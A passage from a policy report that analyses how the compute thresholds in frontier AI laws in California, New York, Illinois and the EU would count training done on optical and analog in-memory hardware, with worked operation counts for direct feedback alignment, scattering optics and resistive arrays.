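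A court might still give weight to New York's change from an open category to a closed list, because courts often presume that legislators who change a statute's wording intend to change its meaning. That presumption is weaker here because the legislature replaced the entire article instead of editing one phrase. The new text also refers to a "quantity of computing power", which the old text did not, and this slightly strengthens the measure reading. On balance, the literal reading is still the better interpretation of the amended law.

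New York can clarify the count more easily than California. The amended act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules to implement the law. The office could adopt a rule on how to count operations on mixed hardware, but a court could strike it down if it contradicted the definition. From 2028, the office must also report every year on developments relevant to the law and recommend any updates. The law exempts accredited New York universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, so their experiments with analog training would normally fall outside it however the office counted operations.

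### California's annual review

In California, changing the definition takes a new law. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. According to a later California Assembly analysis, legislators replaced this power with an annual report from the Department of Technology. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the department must recommend to the Legislature whether and how to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer.

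LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on the expert report that preceded SB 53, warned before the law passed that better efficiency and distillation could make compute thresholds obsolete. Analog hardware could instead make the threshold's unit obsolete, even if the number remained suitable.

The department invited comments on all three definitions through an online form and considered only those received before 1 June 2026. It said it might publish the responses with respondents' names. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of required reports, still showed no filed report in August. The department appears to have made no recommendations by 5 December 2026, and it is unclear whether anyone raised analog or optical hardware in their comments.

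SB 53 directs the department to favour simple definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify. These aims apply to its recommendations and do not change what the current definition means, but they are useful for testing the two readings.

The measure reading is better for early determination when the hardware multiplies by stored weights. A developer that plans a model with 300 billion parameters and 80 trillion tokens can calculate 1.44×10^26 operations before buying any equipment. For a literal count, it also has to predict how the work will be divided between optical and digital hardware. If optical units did the whole forward pass, the digital count would be 9.6×10^25, just below the threshold. If they did only nine tenths of it, the count would be 1.008×10^26, just above. A developer may not be able to predict the split that precisely, especially with new hardware.

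The literal reading can be simpler in that it needs no rule for converting light or current into digital operations. A developer could count its GPU hours and ignore the other hardware. But it would also need the GPUs' utilisation, which may be hard to estimate if they spend time waiting for the optical units. The measure reading can use the 6ND formula to avoid this problem for an ordinary language model, but not for a device whose digital equivalent is ambiguous.

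An outsider who knows the parameter and token counts can check the 1.44×10^26 figure, but checking a literal count also requires knowing how much of the work the optical units did. Developers often keep the parameter and token counts secret, and a cloud provider's records might then confirm the GPU part but contain little about optical equipment in the developer's own building. The measure reading is easier to verify if developers disclose model and data size, while the literal reading is easier to verify if a cloud provider's chip records are the only evidence.

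The department's review is separate from proposals that Newsom announced in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing, emergency shutdown powers and limits on AI that designs its own successors. One proposal would apply baseline standards to all AI companies. If the Legislature adopted it without a compute threshold, the operation count would matter less for those standards, but it would still determine who has SB 53's existing duties.

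### Illinois and the federal government

Illinois is the third state with a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report from the think tank AEI, says that California, New York and Illinois have all enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the New York and Illinois frameworks as inspired by California's SB 53. Illinois may still treat analog work differently, since New York's December law had the same 10^26 figure as California's but covered a broader category of operations. A developer with a hybrid run would have to check the exact wording of the Illinois statute.

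As of 5 December 2026, no federal law appears to have displaced these state laws. President Trump issued an executive order on a national AI policy framework in December 2025, and the White House sent recommendations to Congress in March 2026, but states have continued to enact AI laws, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. In August, ARI's blueprint for federal rules reported that Congress was still weighing many proposals (ARI, 2026).

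A federal definition could affect California even if Congress left state laws in place. The Department of Technology must align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress used the term "computational operations" and gave integer and floating-point operations as examples, the department would have a reason to recommend the broader wording that New York abandoned.

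## A language model trained partly with scattered light

Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, trained a language model with 1.07 billion parameters on a graphics chip and an optical device from the French company LightOn. They believe that models of this size are a record for unconventional training hardware. The paper appeared in PNAS in 2026, according to the reference list of *High-capacity computing with self-rectification nonlinear optical neural processor* (2026). By the estimate below, light did about 0.13% of the arithmetic, so the literal and measure readings give almost the same total. The training method affects the total more, because one version of it removes the need for about a third of the usual operations on any hardware.

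### Sending the error straight to each layer

In ordinary training, called backpropagation, the error signal δ for layer l comes from the next layer's signal and that layer's transposed weights:

δₗ = (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁) ⊙ g′(hₗ)

Here g is the activation function, which the layer applies to each of its outputs hₗ, and g′ is its slope. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The product in brackets passes errors back and accounts for 2ND of the 6ND operations.

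Direct feedback alignment replaces that product. It multiplies the error e at the network's output by a fixed random matrix Tₗ:

δₗ = (Tₗ e) ⊙ g′(hₗ)

A training step then goes as follows:

1. The network processes a batch in the usual forward pass, and the computer works out the error at the output.
2. A random matrix turns that error into a signal for each layer.
3. Each layer multiplies its signal by the slope of its activation function.
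4. Each layer combines the result with its own inputs to get its weight gradients, and updates its weights.

No layer has to wait for the one after it, so all of them can update at once. The random signal is a poor guide at first, but the forward weights gradually adjust until it points in roughly the right direction, a process researchers call alignment. An older version of the method, which still sends the error back layer by layer, but through random matrices, had a 2.1% error rate on handwritten digits, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation, according to *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*.

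The method suits optics because the random matrix never changes and nobody needs to know its entries. As *Photonic online learning* explains, a single piece of scattering material can supply the whole matrix.

### How scattering multiplies

A laser lights a panel of about a million tiny mirrors, each of which either sends its light onward or discards it. The pattern of mirrors represents the error, but each mirror can only be on or off, so the computer first rounds each entry of the error to −1, 0 or 1 and sends the positive and negative entries separately. The light then passes through a material that scatters it many times, and a camera with about two million pixels records the result.

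Light from each mirror reaches each pixel along a different set of scattered paths, which determine its amplitude and phase on arrival. These contributions add up at the pixel, so the light field there equals one row of a random matrix multiplied by the error.

The camera records only the brightness, which is the square of the field, and therefore cannot tell a field of 2 from a field of −2. Wang and colleagues solve this with a fixed reference pattern r:

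Te = (|Tr|² + |Te|² − |T(r − e)|²) / (2|Tr|)

Suppose that at one pixel the reference produces a field of 3 and the error a field of 2. The camera measures 9 for the reference, 4 for the error and 1 for the difference between the patterns, so the formula gives (9 + 4 − 1)/6 = 2. If the error's field were −2, the third measurement would be 25 and the result −2. Real fields also have a phase, which changes the effective matrix but leaves it random. A full multiplication takes four passes of light. The computer then combines the measurements with a few ordinary operations per output, and these operations count under either reading.

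The scattering matrix fits the statutory wording especially poorly because it is a physical property of the material that nobody has measured, and it was never a set of numbers in any format. An analog memory array at least stores weights that someone chose. A lawyer could still try to call multiplication by the scattering matrix an integer operation, because the inputs are −1, 0 or 1 and the camera's readings are 8-bit integers.

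The material also drifts by about 3% over 20 hours on the team's measure. In simulations with a small digit-recognition network, much larger drift did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

### What the team trained

The language model is a Transformer, the standard design for such models, with 40 blocks and a width of 2,040. The team trained it on about 1.2 million tokens of film dialogue. They also trained a vision model to predict surface temperatures from emissions, and a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise.

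| Model | Parameters | With light | Backpropagation | Result with light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 1.07 billion | 20 hours | 2 hours | Learned more slowly |
| Climate | 134 million | 13 hours | 53 minutes | Similar errors |
| Digit images | 129 million | 46.9 hours | 6.7 hours | Slightly higher loss |
| Animal faces | 129 million | 14.2 hours | 2.1 hours | Blurrier images |

The language model learned the format of a script, but its sentences lacked logical connections. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to its very short context of 24 tokens, which they chose because the number of optical multiplications grows with context length. The scattered light did help the model learn, since it did better than a version in which only the last block learned.

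In separate speed tests on simple networks, the optical method overtook backpropagation at 96 layers of 3,080 neurons, taking 13.09 milliseconds per example against 13.39. Most of that gain seems to come from the algorithm, direct feedback alignment. When the team ran the same algorithm entirely on a graphics chip, it was faster than the optical version at every size they report, from about 50 times faster for small matrices to 2% faster at the chip's memory limit. Beyond that limit, only the optical version could run, because the scattering material stores the random matrix without using chip memory.

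The energy figures are similar. For a network of 100 layers with 4,200 neurons each, backpropagation used 26.1 joules per example, direct feedback alignment on a graphics chip used 21.6, and the optical version used 19.6. These figures are for a fixed number of steps, and a method that learns more slowly needs more steps.

### Counting the language run

In the 6ND rule, D should be about 58 million tokens. The corpus has 1,208,114 tokens and the model went through it twice, but training used overlapping windows of 24 tokens, so the model processed each token about 24 times per pass. Wang and colleagues give the number of optical multiplications per pass as the number of tokens times the context length. Counting each token only once per pass would give 2.4 million.

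6ND = 6 × 1.07×10^9 × 5.8×10^7 ≈ 3.7×10^17

The light multiplied one error vector per processed token by a 2,040 × 2,040 matrix, and all the blocks that used optical feedback shared the result. The digital equivalent is

2 × 2,040² × 5.8×10^7 ≈ 4.8×10^14,

or 0.13% of the total. Everything else ran on the graphics chip: the forward pass, the weight gradients, and the passing of errors within each block.

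Wang and colleagues report that 330 million parameters, nearly a third of the model, "directly received" the optical signal. This figure matches the size of the fully connected layers in the 39 blocks that got optical feedback. The graphics chip computed all the updates to these parameters, so the figure does not measure the share of training that light performed.

A provider that used the Commission's 6PD formula with the size of the corpus as D would get 7.8×10^15, about 48 times too low. The Commission's more general formula avoids this error because it multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each. Leaving out the optical operations would lower the total by only about a thousandth. All of these counts are far below the EU threshold, which is 27 million times the full total of 3.7×10^17.

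Optical operations make up a larger share of training compute in a shallow, wide network. The team also trained a four-layer network on the climate data, with optical feedback to every layer but the last. The layer sizes they list add up to about 1.15 billion weights, not the 1.3 billion they state. At the listed sizes, the forward pass and weight gradients take about 4.6 billion operations per example. A single optical multiplication by a 13,824 × 13,824 matrix is equivalent to another 380 million operations, or nearly 8% of the combined total.

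### Every layer, or only between blocks

*Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation* (Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues, 2022) calculates how direct feedback alignment changes the 6ND rule. If every layer gets the random signal, training doesn't have to pass errors back through the weights, which removes 2ND operations. One random multiplication per token replaces them, adding 2d²D operations for a model of width d. A standard Transformer has about 12d² weights in each block, so this addition is negligible in a deep model, and the total is about 4ND.

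That third of the work has not moved to the optical device. Neither machine does it.

The language model used a different version, in which the random signal enters at the end of each block and ordinary backpropagation carries it through the block. Filipovich and colleagues estimate that this version takes about 6ND operations. A careful implementation might need slightly fewer, because errors don't have to pass back out of the block through the three matrices that feed its attention step. Those matrices hold a quarter of the block's weights, so skipping this step removes at most a quarter of the 2ND operations used to propagate errors, leaving at least 5.5ND in total.

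Fomin, Batanov and colleagues (2026), in *Promise and pitfalls of random projection algorithms for optical processors*, count the operations in a third version, in which each layer has its own random matrix. The optical device then does one multiplication per layer, and if the layers are square, the digital equivalent of its work rises to about 2ND. They put this at up to half of all the computation, but the correct maximum is a third. They underestimate the computation needed for the weight gradients, which grows with the square of the layer's width, as it does for the other two products.

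The choice of version can move a model across a threshold. Take the earlier invented model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, and assume square layers in the last row:

| Training method | Digital operations | Digital equivalent of the light | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1.2×10^25 | None | Yes |
| Random signal between blocks | 1.1–1.2×10^25 | Negligible | Yes |
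| Random signal at every layer, one shared matrix | 8×10^24 | Negligible | No |
| Random signal at every layer, separate matrices | 8×10^24 | Up to 4×10^24 | Only if the light counts |

The two readings disagree only in the last row. A developer would have little reason to train that way, since Wang and colleagues say layers can share random entries without a noticeable effect on training. In the third row, both readings put the model below the threshold, although 6PD would put it above. A provider could fairly use a coefficient of four instead of six there, as Erben and colleagues do for frozen weights, because nobody performs the missing operations.

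The developer would get a lower count but a worse model. In *Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures* (2020), a Transformer's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 29.8 with backpropagation, 52.0 with random feedback after each block, and 93.3 with feedback after every layer within the blocks. Filipovich and colleagues trained models of 57 to 509 million parameters and found that the gap widens with scale. By their fits, ten times more compute lowers the loss by about 15% with backpropagation but only 9% with direct feedback alignment. They found no amount of compute at which direct feedback alignment was worth using, even when they assumed that a coprocessor eliminated the compute needed for both the backward pass and the weight updates.

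Newer variants may do better. *Scaling Direct Feedback Learning with Jacobian Alignment Guarantees* (Caillon, Fagnou and colleagues, 2026) proposes one because the plain method still performs poorly on modern Transformers. For now, a developer that wanted to evade a threshold would probably be better off training a smaller model in the ordinary way.

### A speed rating made of pixels

Wang and colleagues rate the optical device at 1,500 trillion operations per second on less than 30 watts. The computer beside it drew about 474 watts while training the language model. The rating assumes that the device uses every mirror and every camera pixel:

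2 × (912 × 1,140 mirrors) × (2,048 × 1,088 pixels) ≈ 4.6×10^12 operations per pass 

At 340 passes a second, that gives about 1,500 trillion operations per second. (The paper's supplement prints 4.6×10^9 per pass, but its formula gives the higher figure.) The language model needed only 2,040 inputs and outputs, and the supplement reports 6 billion operations per second for that task. This figure counts each multiply-accumulate as one operation, while the headline rating counts it as two. By the usual convention of counting two, the device did about 12 billion operations per second, less than a hundred-thousandth of its rating.

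A hardware-based estimate could therefore be far too high. If a provider used the rating without adjustment and assumed 50% utilisation, as the Commission does in its examples, 20 hours of use would give 5.4×10^19 operations. That is about 145 times the total for the whole run and over 100,000 times the digital equivalent of the optical computation.

Wang and colleagues warn against comparing the rating directly with those of electronic chips because each multiplication takes four passes, the numbers have low precision, and nobody can choose the matrix. They compare training times instead of compute budgets because they consider FLOPs "ambiguous or inapplicable" for the optical device. This supports the literal reading as a description of the hardware, though in the same supplement they also calculate "equivalent operations" to work out a speed.

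Fomin and colleagues calculate a similar rating with the formula 2fn², where f is frames per second and n is the number of inputs. At 1,000 frames per second, such a device would need about 1.3 million inputs to overtake an Nvidia H100 NVL working in FP8. That is far more than the width of any layer in the language model.

### One lens, several counts

Even at full utilisation, the digital equivalent can depend on which digital method is compared, as it does for Q.ANT's optical Fourier transform. A lens raises the same problem on a larger scale. Under the right conditions, the light field one focal length behind a lens is the Fourier transform of the field one focal length in front of it.

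For a field of a million pixels, the direct method uses a million-by-million matrix of complex numbers. Each entry takes eight real operations, six to multiply and two to add, so the total is about 8×10^12 operations. The fast Fourier transform takes about 10^8, or 80,000 times fewer.

Suppose a developer uses such lenses in training at 1,000 frames per second for 100 days. Reaching 10^25 operations would take about 145 lenses if operations are counted by the direct method, and nearly 12 million if they are counted by the fast Fourier transform.

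The fast Fourier transform does not give the minimum count either. In November 2026, OpenAI proved that, in the standard theoretical model, a transform of n points needs only about n√(log n) operations, and a formal version of the proof was checked in the proof language Lean. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, calculates that for a million points this could cut the count by a factor of four or five at most, which would bring the lens's count down to around 2×10^7. This is only a rough figure because the proof gives no explicit constants and its model of computation does not count data movement. If a law based a lens's count on the best known digital method, the count could fall whenever someone published a better algorithm, even if the lens and the model it helped train stayed the same.

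Ordinary matrix products have the same problem in principle. The 6ND rule assumes the textbook method, which takes about 2n³ operations to multiply two n × n matrices. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI has proved that the exponent in the fastest possible method is exactly 9/4. For n = 10,000, the textbook method takes 2×10^12 operations, while n^(9/4) is 10^9. Unknown constant factors could cancel that saving at any practical size. Still, 6ND relies on a convention about how to multiply, which works because nearly all developers of digital models multiply in much the same way.

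### Cheaper substitutes for a random matrix

A computer can use a shortcut to calculate a lens's output exactly because the Fourier transform has a regular structure. A scattering material has no such structure, so a computer would need roughly the full 2n² operations to reproduce its output exactly for n inputs and n outputs. However, direct feedback alignment needs only a matrix that is random enough, not the material's exact output.

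A standard way to imitate a large random matrix with little computation is to flip the signs of the inputs at random, apply a Walsh–Hadamard transform, and repeat both steps a few times. The transform uses only additions and subtractions. The usual fast method takes n log₂ n operations to transform n inputs, and OpenAI's result lowers that number too.

If the language model's 2,040 inputs were padded to 2,048, three rounds of transforms would take about 74,000 operations, compared with 8.3 million for the full matrix. Over the whole run, the digital equivalent of the optical computation would fall from 4.8×10^14 operations to about 4.3×10^12. The reduction is much larger at the device's maximum size, where three separate sets of transforms would cover all the camera pixels and the rate would fall from 1,500 trillion operations per second to about 0.07 trillion.

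It is unclear whether this substitute would have trained the language model equally well, but some evidence suggests that the method tolerates simpler matrices. The early digit-recognition experiments matched backpropagation even after the researchers removed half the entries of both the forward and the feedback matrices. *Direct Feedback Alignment With Sparse Connections for Local Learning* (Crafton, Parihar and colleagues, 2019) also uses feedback matrices that are mostly zeros, so each neuron needs only a fraction of the error information. A digital chip can skip the zeros, which lowers the equivalent operation count again.

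A rule based on digital equivalents would therefore have to define "the same work". If it means the same output, the full matrix is the right comparison, and anyone can calculate the count from the number of inputs and outputs. If it means the same benefit to training, a much lower count may be correct, but someone would have to train the model both ways to determine that count.

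## Training inside analog memory arrays

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, scattered light did about a thousandth of the arithmetic. An analog memory array could in principle perform all the multiplications by a network's weights and also update those weights in place. On a literal reading of the thresholds, few operations in training such a model would count, apart from those in attention. This is still a laboratory technique. The largest networks trained on physical arrays appear to have about 200,000 weights, and all the larger results come from simulations on digital computers.

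### Three products in one grid

*Acceleration of Deep Neural Network Training with Resistive Cross-Point Devices* (Gokmen and Vlasov, 2016) describes how one array could perform all three matrix products in a training step. For the forward product, voltages go in on one set of wires and currents come out on the other, as in the small array described at the start.

To pass errors back, the machine swaps the roles of the input and output wires. In the small array, the first output had weights 1 and 2 and the second had weights 3 and 4. If both outputs have an error of 1, the machine puts 0.1 volts on each output wire and reads 4 microamps on the first input wire and 6 on the second. These currents correspond to the sums 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the array has multiplied the errors by the transposed matrix without rearranging the stored weights.

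The third product, the weight update, is harder because neither of its factors is stored in the array. Each weight has to change by the learning rate times its input times its error. Gokmen and Vlasov turn each input into a random train of pulses on its row and each error into another on its column, with more pulses for larger numbers. Each pulse has half the voltage needed to change a device, so a device's conductance changes only when a row pulse and a column pulse overlap.

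Suppose an input is 0.5, an error is 0.4 and each train has ten time slots. The row fires in about half the slots and the column in 40% of them, so they overlap in about 20%, or two slots out of ten. The number of overlaps is therefore proportional to the product on average:

average change = 10 × Δw × x × δ,

where Δw is the change from one overlap, x the input and δ the error. If Δw is 0.001, the average change here is 0.002, the same as ordinary training would make with a learning rate of 0.01. Opposite voltages lower the weight instead of raising it. Every device in the array does this at once, so the update takes the same time whatever the array's size.

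Gokmen and Vlasov tested the method in simulation on a network with 235,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits. Ten slots were enough to match the 2.0% error rate of ordinary training.

### Counting one training vector

Their design uses arrays of 4,096 × 4,096 devices, because longer wires would delay and weaken the signals too much. Such an array holds 16.8 million weights (in practice a pair of arrays, to allow negative values). By the usual convention, each of the three products takes two operations per weight. For one training vector, such as one token passing through one layer, the count is:

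| Step | Digital equivalent of the array's work | Conversions | Other digital operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward product | 33.6 million | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| Passing errors back | 33.6 million | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| Weight update | 33.6 million | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Total | 100.7 million | 24,576 | 16,384 |

The first two steps each convert 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. The table includes one digital operation per output for the activation function or its slope, following Gokmen and Vlasov. The update step converts 4,096 inputs and 4,096 errors into pulse trains. Setting the pulse rates takes about two more operations per row, according to *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training* (Rasch, Carta and colleagues, 2024).

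Even if every conversion counts as an operation, the edges of the array perform about 41,000 operations, or 0.04% of the number performed inside it. If each activation function took ten operations instead of one, the share would still be about 0.1%.

A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters would fill about 6,000 of these arrays. In Gokmen and Vlasov's design, the forward and backward steps take 80 nanoseconds each and the update takes 20. If all the arrays worked at once, training on 20 trillion tokens would take about 42 days. The digital equivalent is 1.2×10^25 operations, above the EU threshold, while the array edges would perform about 5×10^21. Attention would add about 1.5×10^24 digital operations at the sequence length and width assumed earlier, so it would make up nearly all of the literal count.

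The design's speed ratings could also mislead a provider making a hardware-based estimate. Gokmen and Vlasov rate the forward and backward steps at 419 trillion operations per second, counting two operations per weight, but they rate the update at 839 trillion "updates" per second, counting one per weight. The usual convention counts two operations per weight for the update as well, which would double the second figure.

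### Uneven devices and the Tiki-Taka algorithms

Real devices do not change conductance in equal steps. In Gokmen and Vlasov's simulations, a device needed at least 600 distinct levels, and its upward and downward steps had to match within about 5%. When several imperfections were combined, each at its individual limit, the error rate rose from 2.0% to 5.0%. Many materials fall well short of these requirements. Phase-change memory, for example, can raise its conductance gradually but must be reset to lower it.

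Unequal upward and downward steps bias the weights because gradients fluctuate. If a weight gets as many upward pulses as downward ones, it should end where it began, but a device with larger upward steps will drift upward. *Algorithm for Training Neural Networks on Resistive Device Arrays* (2019) describes the result as an unintended extra term in the training objective that competes with the intended one. The paper's remedy, the Tiki-Taka algorithm, uses two arrays that continually exchange information. One accumulates gradients, and the other holds the weights for the forward and backward products.

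A later version adds a digital store between the two arrays. Every few vectors, the machine reads one row of the gradient array and adds it to the store. When an entry in the store passes a threshold, the machine sends a pulse to the matching device in the weight array. This filters out much of the noise, but it requires knowing each gradient device's zero point, the conductance at which its upward and downward steps are equal. In simulations by Rasch and colleagues, zero-point errors of about 5% of the weight range already did noticeable harm.

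Two proposed improvements address errors in the stored zero point. The first periodically flips the sign of the incoming gradients and flips it back after reading. If the zero point is wrong by 3 and the gradient is 1, the readings are 3 + 1 = 4 and 3 − 1 = 2. Subtracting them cancels the error and leaves 2, twice the gradient. The second, AGAD, also flips the signs, but it replaces the stored zero point with a running average of recent readings, which a digital processor calculates.

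These corrections hardly affect the count. For a 4,096 × 4,096 array with one row read for every two vectors, AGAD adds about 12,000 arithmetic operations per vector, by the formula Rasch and colleagues give. The digital store needs an entry for every weight, so its memory grows with the square of the array's width, but compute thresholds count only operations, and the processor works on one row at a time.

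Wear is a more serious limit. In one simulated network, the busiest gradient devices received between 0.5 and 4 pulses per training image, about 10,000 times as many as the weight devices. At one pulse per token, the 20-trillion-token run above would send 20 trillion pulses through each gradient device. Rasch and colleagues think today's resistive memory (ReRAM) cannot endure even many millions of pulses, though capacitors and electrochemical devices have essentially no such limit.

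### What has run on real chips

Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Analog Training Scale*, list studies that put all of a network's learned matrix weights into analog arrays, and separate physical experiments from simulations. These entries from their list show the gap:

| Year | Evidence | Task | Weights in analog arrays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Hardware | Handwritten digits | 165,000 |
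| 2018 | Hardware | Small photographs | 205,000 |
| 2020 | Hardware | Handwritten digits | 199,000 |
| 2025 | Hardware | Handwritten letters | 900 |
| 2020 | Simulation | Small photographs | 34 million |
| 2024 | Simulation | Small photographs | 4.3 million |
| 2026 | Simulation | Web text | 123.5 million |

None of the post-2020 hardware experiments that Wu and colleagues list has more than about 8,200 weights. The 2024 simulation is by Rasch and colleagues, who also simulated three smaller networks and got close to the accuracy of floating-point training. The 2026 simulation is of Wu and colleagues' own language model.

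Even physical experiments seldom keep the whole training step in the array. *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays* (2026) notes that some earlier teams computed the backward pass in software, and that the one that ran it in hardware used six devices on a toy logic problem. *A Fully-Integrated Memristor Chip for Edge Learning* describes a more integrated chip, STELLAR, with 1,568 × 100 devices representing 784 × 100 weights. The chip avoids backpropagation by training only the second layer of a two-layer network, and it sets the direction of each update from the signs of the inputs, outputs and errors.

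More commonly, researchers train a network in software and then copy the weights onto the devices, as *Hardware implementation of backpropagation using progressive gradient descent for in situ training* explains. In that case, the training is entirely digital, even though the model later runs on analog hardware.

*Implementation of offset corrected AGAD algorithm on 130-nm CMOS technology–based RRAM array* (Lee, Solomon and colleagues, September 2026) was the first report of AGAD running on a physical ReRAM array. The experiment used two 2 × 2 arrays, one for gradients and one for weights. The devices averaged only about nine distinct levels, yet the array learned a set of target weights with a mean squared error of 0.005. The digital store and the running average were outside the arrays.

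That is a useful test of the algorithm, but it doesn't show how much work a literal count would miss at scale. By the method used for the large array, a full training step on a 2 × 2 array replaces 24 digital operations but still needs 20 digital operations at the edges. The array does nearly all the work only when it is large, and nobody appears to have trained a large array this way.

### Pulses, reads and retries

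Counting physical events would give very different totals. In Gokmen and Vlasov's update, each device has ten time slots in which it can change. If each slot counts as a multiplication and an addition, the update takes 336 million operations instead of 33.6 million. The total for one training vector rises from about 101 million to 403 million, and a run of 3×10^24 digital-equivalent operations rises to 1.2×10^25, above the EU threshold. Gokmen and Vlasov simulated their ten-slot trains, but *Device‐Algorithm Co‐Optimization for an On‐Chip Trainable Capacitor‐Based Synaptic Device with IGZO TFT* reports an experiment that used ten-slot trains to train five physical devices.

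Counting only changes to the weights would give a much smaller number. In the simulated network that Rasch and colleagues used to study wear, no weight device received more than 0.0004 pulses per image. At that rate, a 4,096 × 4,096 weight array would change fewer than 7,000 times per training example. Most of the operations would take place in the gradient array, without any lasting change to the model.

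Reads cause a similar problem. The Tiki-Taka algorithms read a row of the gradient array by multiplying the array by a vector with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. If every use of the array counted as a full matrix product, reading 4,096 stored numbers would count as 33.6 million operations. With one read for every two vectors, reads would add a sixth to the total.

An array may also have to repeat a multiplication. In Wu and colleagues' simulated system, if an output exceeds the range of its converter, the controller halves the inputs and repeats the multiplication until all the outputs fit. A count of array uses would include every attempt, although the network needs only one result.

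The number of multiply-accumulates in the network's own calculation stays the same if an engineer changes the length of the pulse trains or the range of a converter. It is the better basis for counting operations, including under the Commerce Department's draft rule.

### Do the converters make it an integer device?

A regulator might try to count the array's work without adopting the measure reading. In Gokmen and Vlasov's design, the array's digital inputs have a resolution of about 5 bits and its digital outputs have 9, so it takes in integers and returns integers. An INT8 unit on a digital chip does the same, and California and New York count integer operations.

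The converters handle only the vectors, translating 8,192 numbers in a forward pass while the array forms 16.8 million products. Each product exists only as a current, which merges with thousands of others before any converter measures it. The weights are stored as conductances, which can take values between the nominal levels, so they are not integers.

Neither the array nor a digital chip that multiplies and adds in one instruction outputs its individual products, so the lack of a separate readout isn't enough to distinguish them. The digital chip's circuits represent each product in exact binary digits, whereas the array represents it as a current with some noise.

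Even if a court accepted that the array performs integer operations, it could still count a whole matrix product as one operation, as it could under the EU definition. A count of 33.6 million requires counting the individual products inside the array, where there are no converters. The converter argument could therefore help show what kind of operation the array performs, but the number of operations would still have to come from a digital-equivalent count.

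The argument is weakest for the weight update, in which pulses change the conductances and no digital number is returned. A regulator could point out that each pulse is either on or off, and that Gokmen and Vlasov describe an overlap of pulses as a logical AND of two bits. That makes the multiplication look digital, but not the addition that follows. Their final specification allows the size of a weight step to vary by 30%, both from one device to another and from one pulse to the next. Ten overlaps therefore do not reliably add ten equal units to the weight, so it is hard to call the whole update an integer operation.

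The converter argument is therefore a weak reply to the literal reading. Any case for counting analog training has to rest on the purpose of the laws or on the words "computation" and "computing power", as it does for optical training.

### Keeping the gradients digital

Some designs use the array only for the forward and backward products and compute the weight gradients on a digital processor. A third of the weight products are then digital and are therefore counted. For one vector and a 4,096 × 4,096 array, the processor does about 33.6 million operations, and the array does the equivalent of 67 million digital operations.

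The main reason is accuracy. A gradient is often the small remainder of large numbers that nearly cancel. Wu and colleagues give the example of adding 10.0 and −9.9, where a small rounding error can be larger than the true answer of 0.1. In a small digital language model, they found that reducing the weights or activations to 8 bits did almost no harm, but reducing the gradients to 8 bits badly disrupted training.

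Their system therefore computes gradients digitally and keeps a running digital total of changes too small for the devices to make. Suppose one pulse changes a weight by 0.002 and the processor calculates three changes of 0.0007. After the second, the total is 0.0014, so the controller sends no pulse. After the third, the total is 0.0021, so the controller sends one pulse and carries 0.0001 forward. Other designs keep a complete high-precision copy of the weights on the processor, as *In Situ Quantization with Memory‐Transistor Transfer Unit Based on Electrochemical Random‐Access Memory* describes for networks with one-bit weights. Calculating updates to this copy can add many operations, although storing it adds few.

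Wu and colleagues simulated language models with 6.8 million to 123.6 million parameters. They use the same formula to calculate compute for their analog and digital runs: 6ND for the products with weights, plus a term for attention. For the largest model, it gives about 2.1×10^18 operations. If someone built the simulated hardware, the work would divide as follows:

| Part of the run | Where it would run | Share |
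|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward products with weights | Analog arrays | 58% |
| Weight gradients | Digital processor | 29% |
| Attention | Digital processor | 13% |

The literal count would be 42% of the total, or about 9×10^17. Wu and colleagues chose their formula to compare learning curves, not to interpret a law. Still, the formula shows that engineers find it natural to assign an analog run the same compute as a digital run of the same model.

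The simulated analog models learned less from that compute. At 30 million parameters, the loss was 4.87, compared with 4.55 for digital training. As the parameter count N grew, loss fell at nearly the same rate for both, in proportion to N^−0.231 for analog training and N^−0.238 for digital, so the gap did not close. The analog fit implies that matching the digital model would take about a third more parameters, and about 80% more compute if training data grew in proportion. An analog run would then count for a little over half as much as a digital run with the same number of operations. This is a rough estimate from single runs at five sizes, but it is well above the zero weight that the literal reading gives the array's share.

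Updates are faster when the gradients are computed inside the array. For a 512 × 512 array, Rasch and colleagues estimate that an update takes 62 nanoseconds with AGAD and about 3,000 nanoseconds with digital gradients. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to move the gradients into the array, apart from any legal threshold. If the devices become accurate enough to allow this, the move will also reduce the literal count by millions of operations per vector.

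## Photonic chips that take in and return digital numbers

Some photonic chips take in and return floating-point numbers but use light to multiply them. The EU's definition of a floating-point operation fits these chips better than it fits analog memory arrays or scattering materials, so the literal reading is weakest for them. But if their operations count because of the numbers they take in and return, the total can depend on the chipmaker's choice of number format. So far, these chips have run sizeable models only after the models were trained elsewhere, and training on the chips themselves has been limited to small demonstrations.

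### Multiplying with interferometers

A Mach–Zehnder interferometer splits light between two paths, delays one of them and recombines the light. The delay shifts the light's phase by an angle θ, which controls how much light leaves through each of two outputs. If beams with amplitudes x₁ and x₂ enter, the outputs are (apart from a phase common to both)

y₁ = x₁ sin(θ/2) + x₂ cos(θ/2)
y₂ = x₁ cos(θ/2) − x₂ sin(θ/2).

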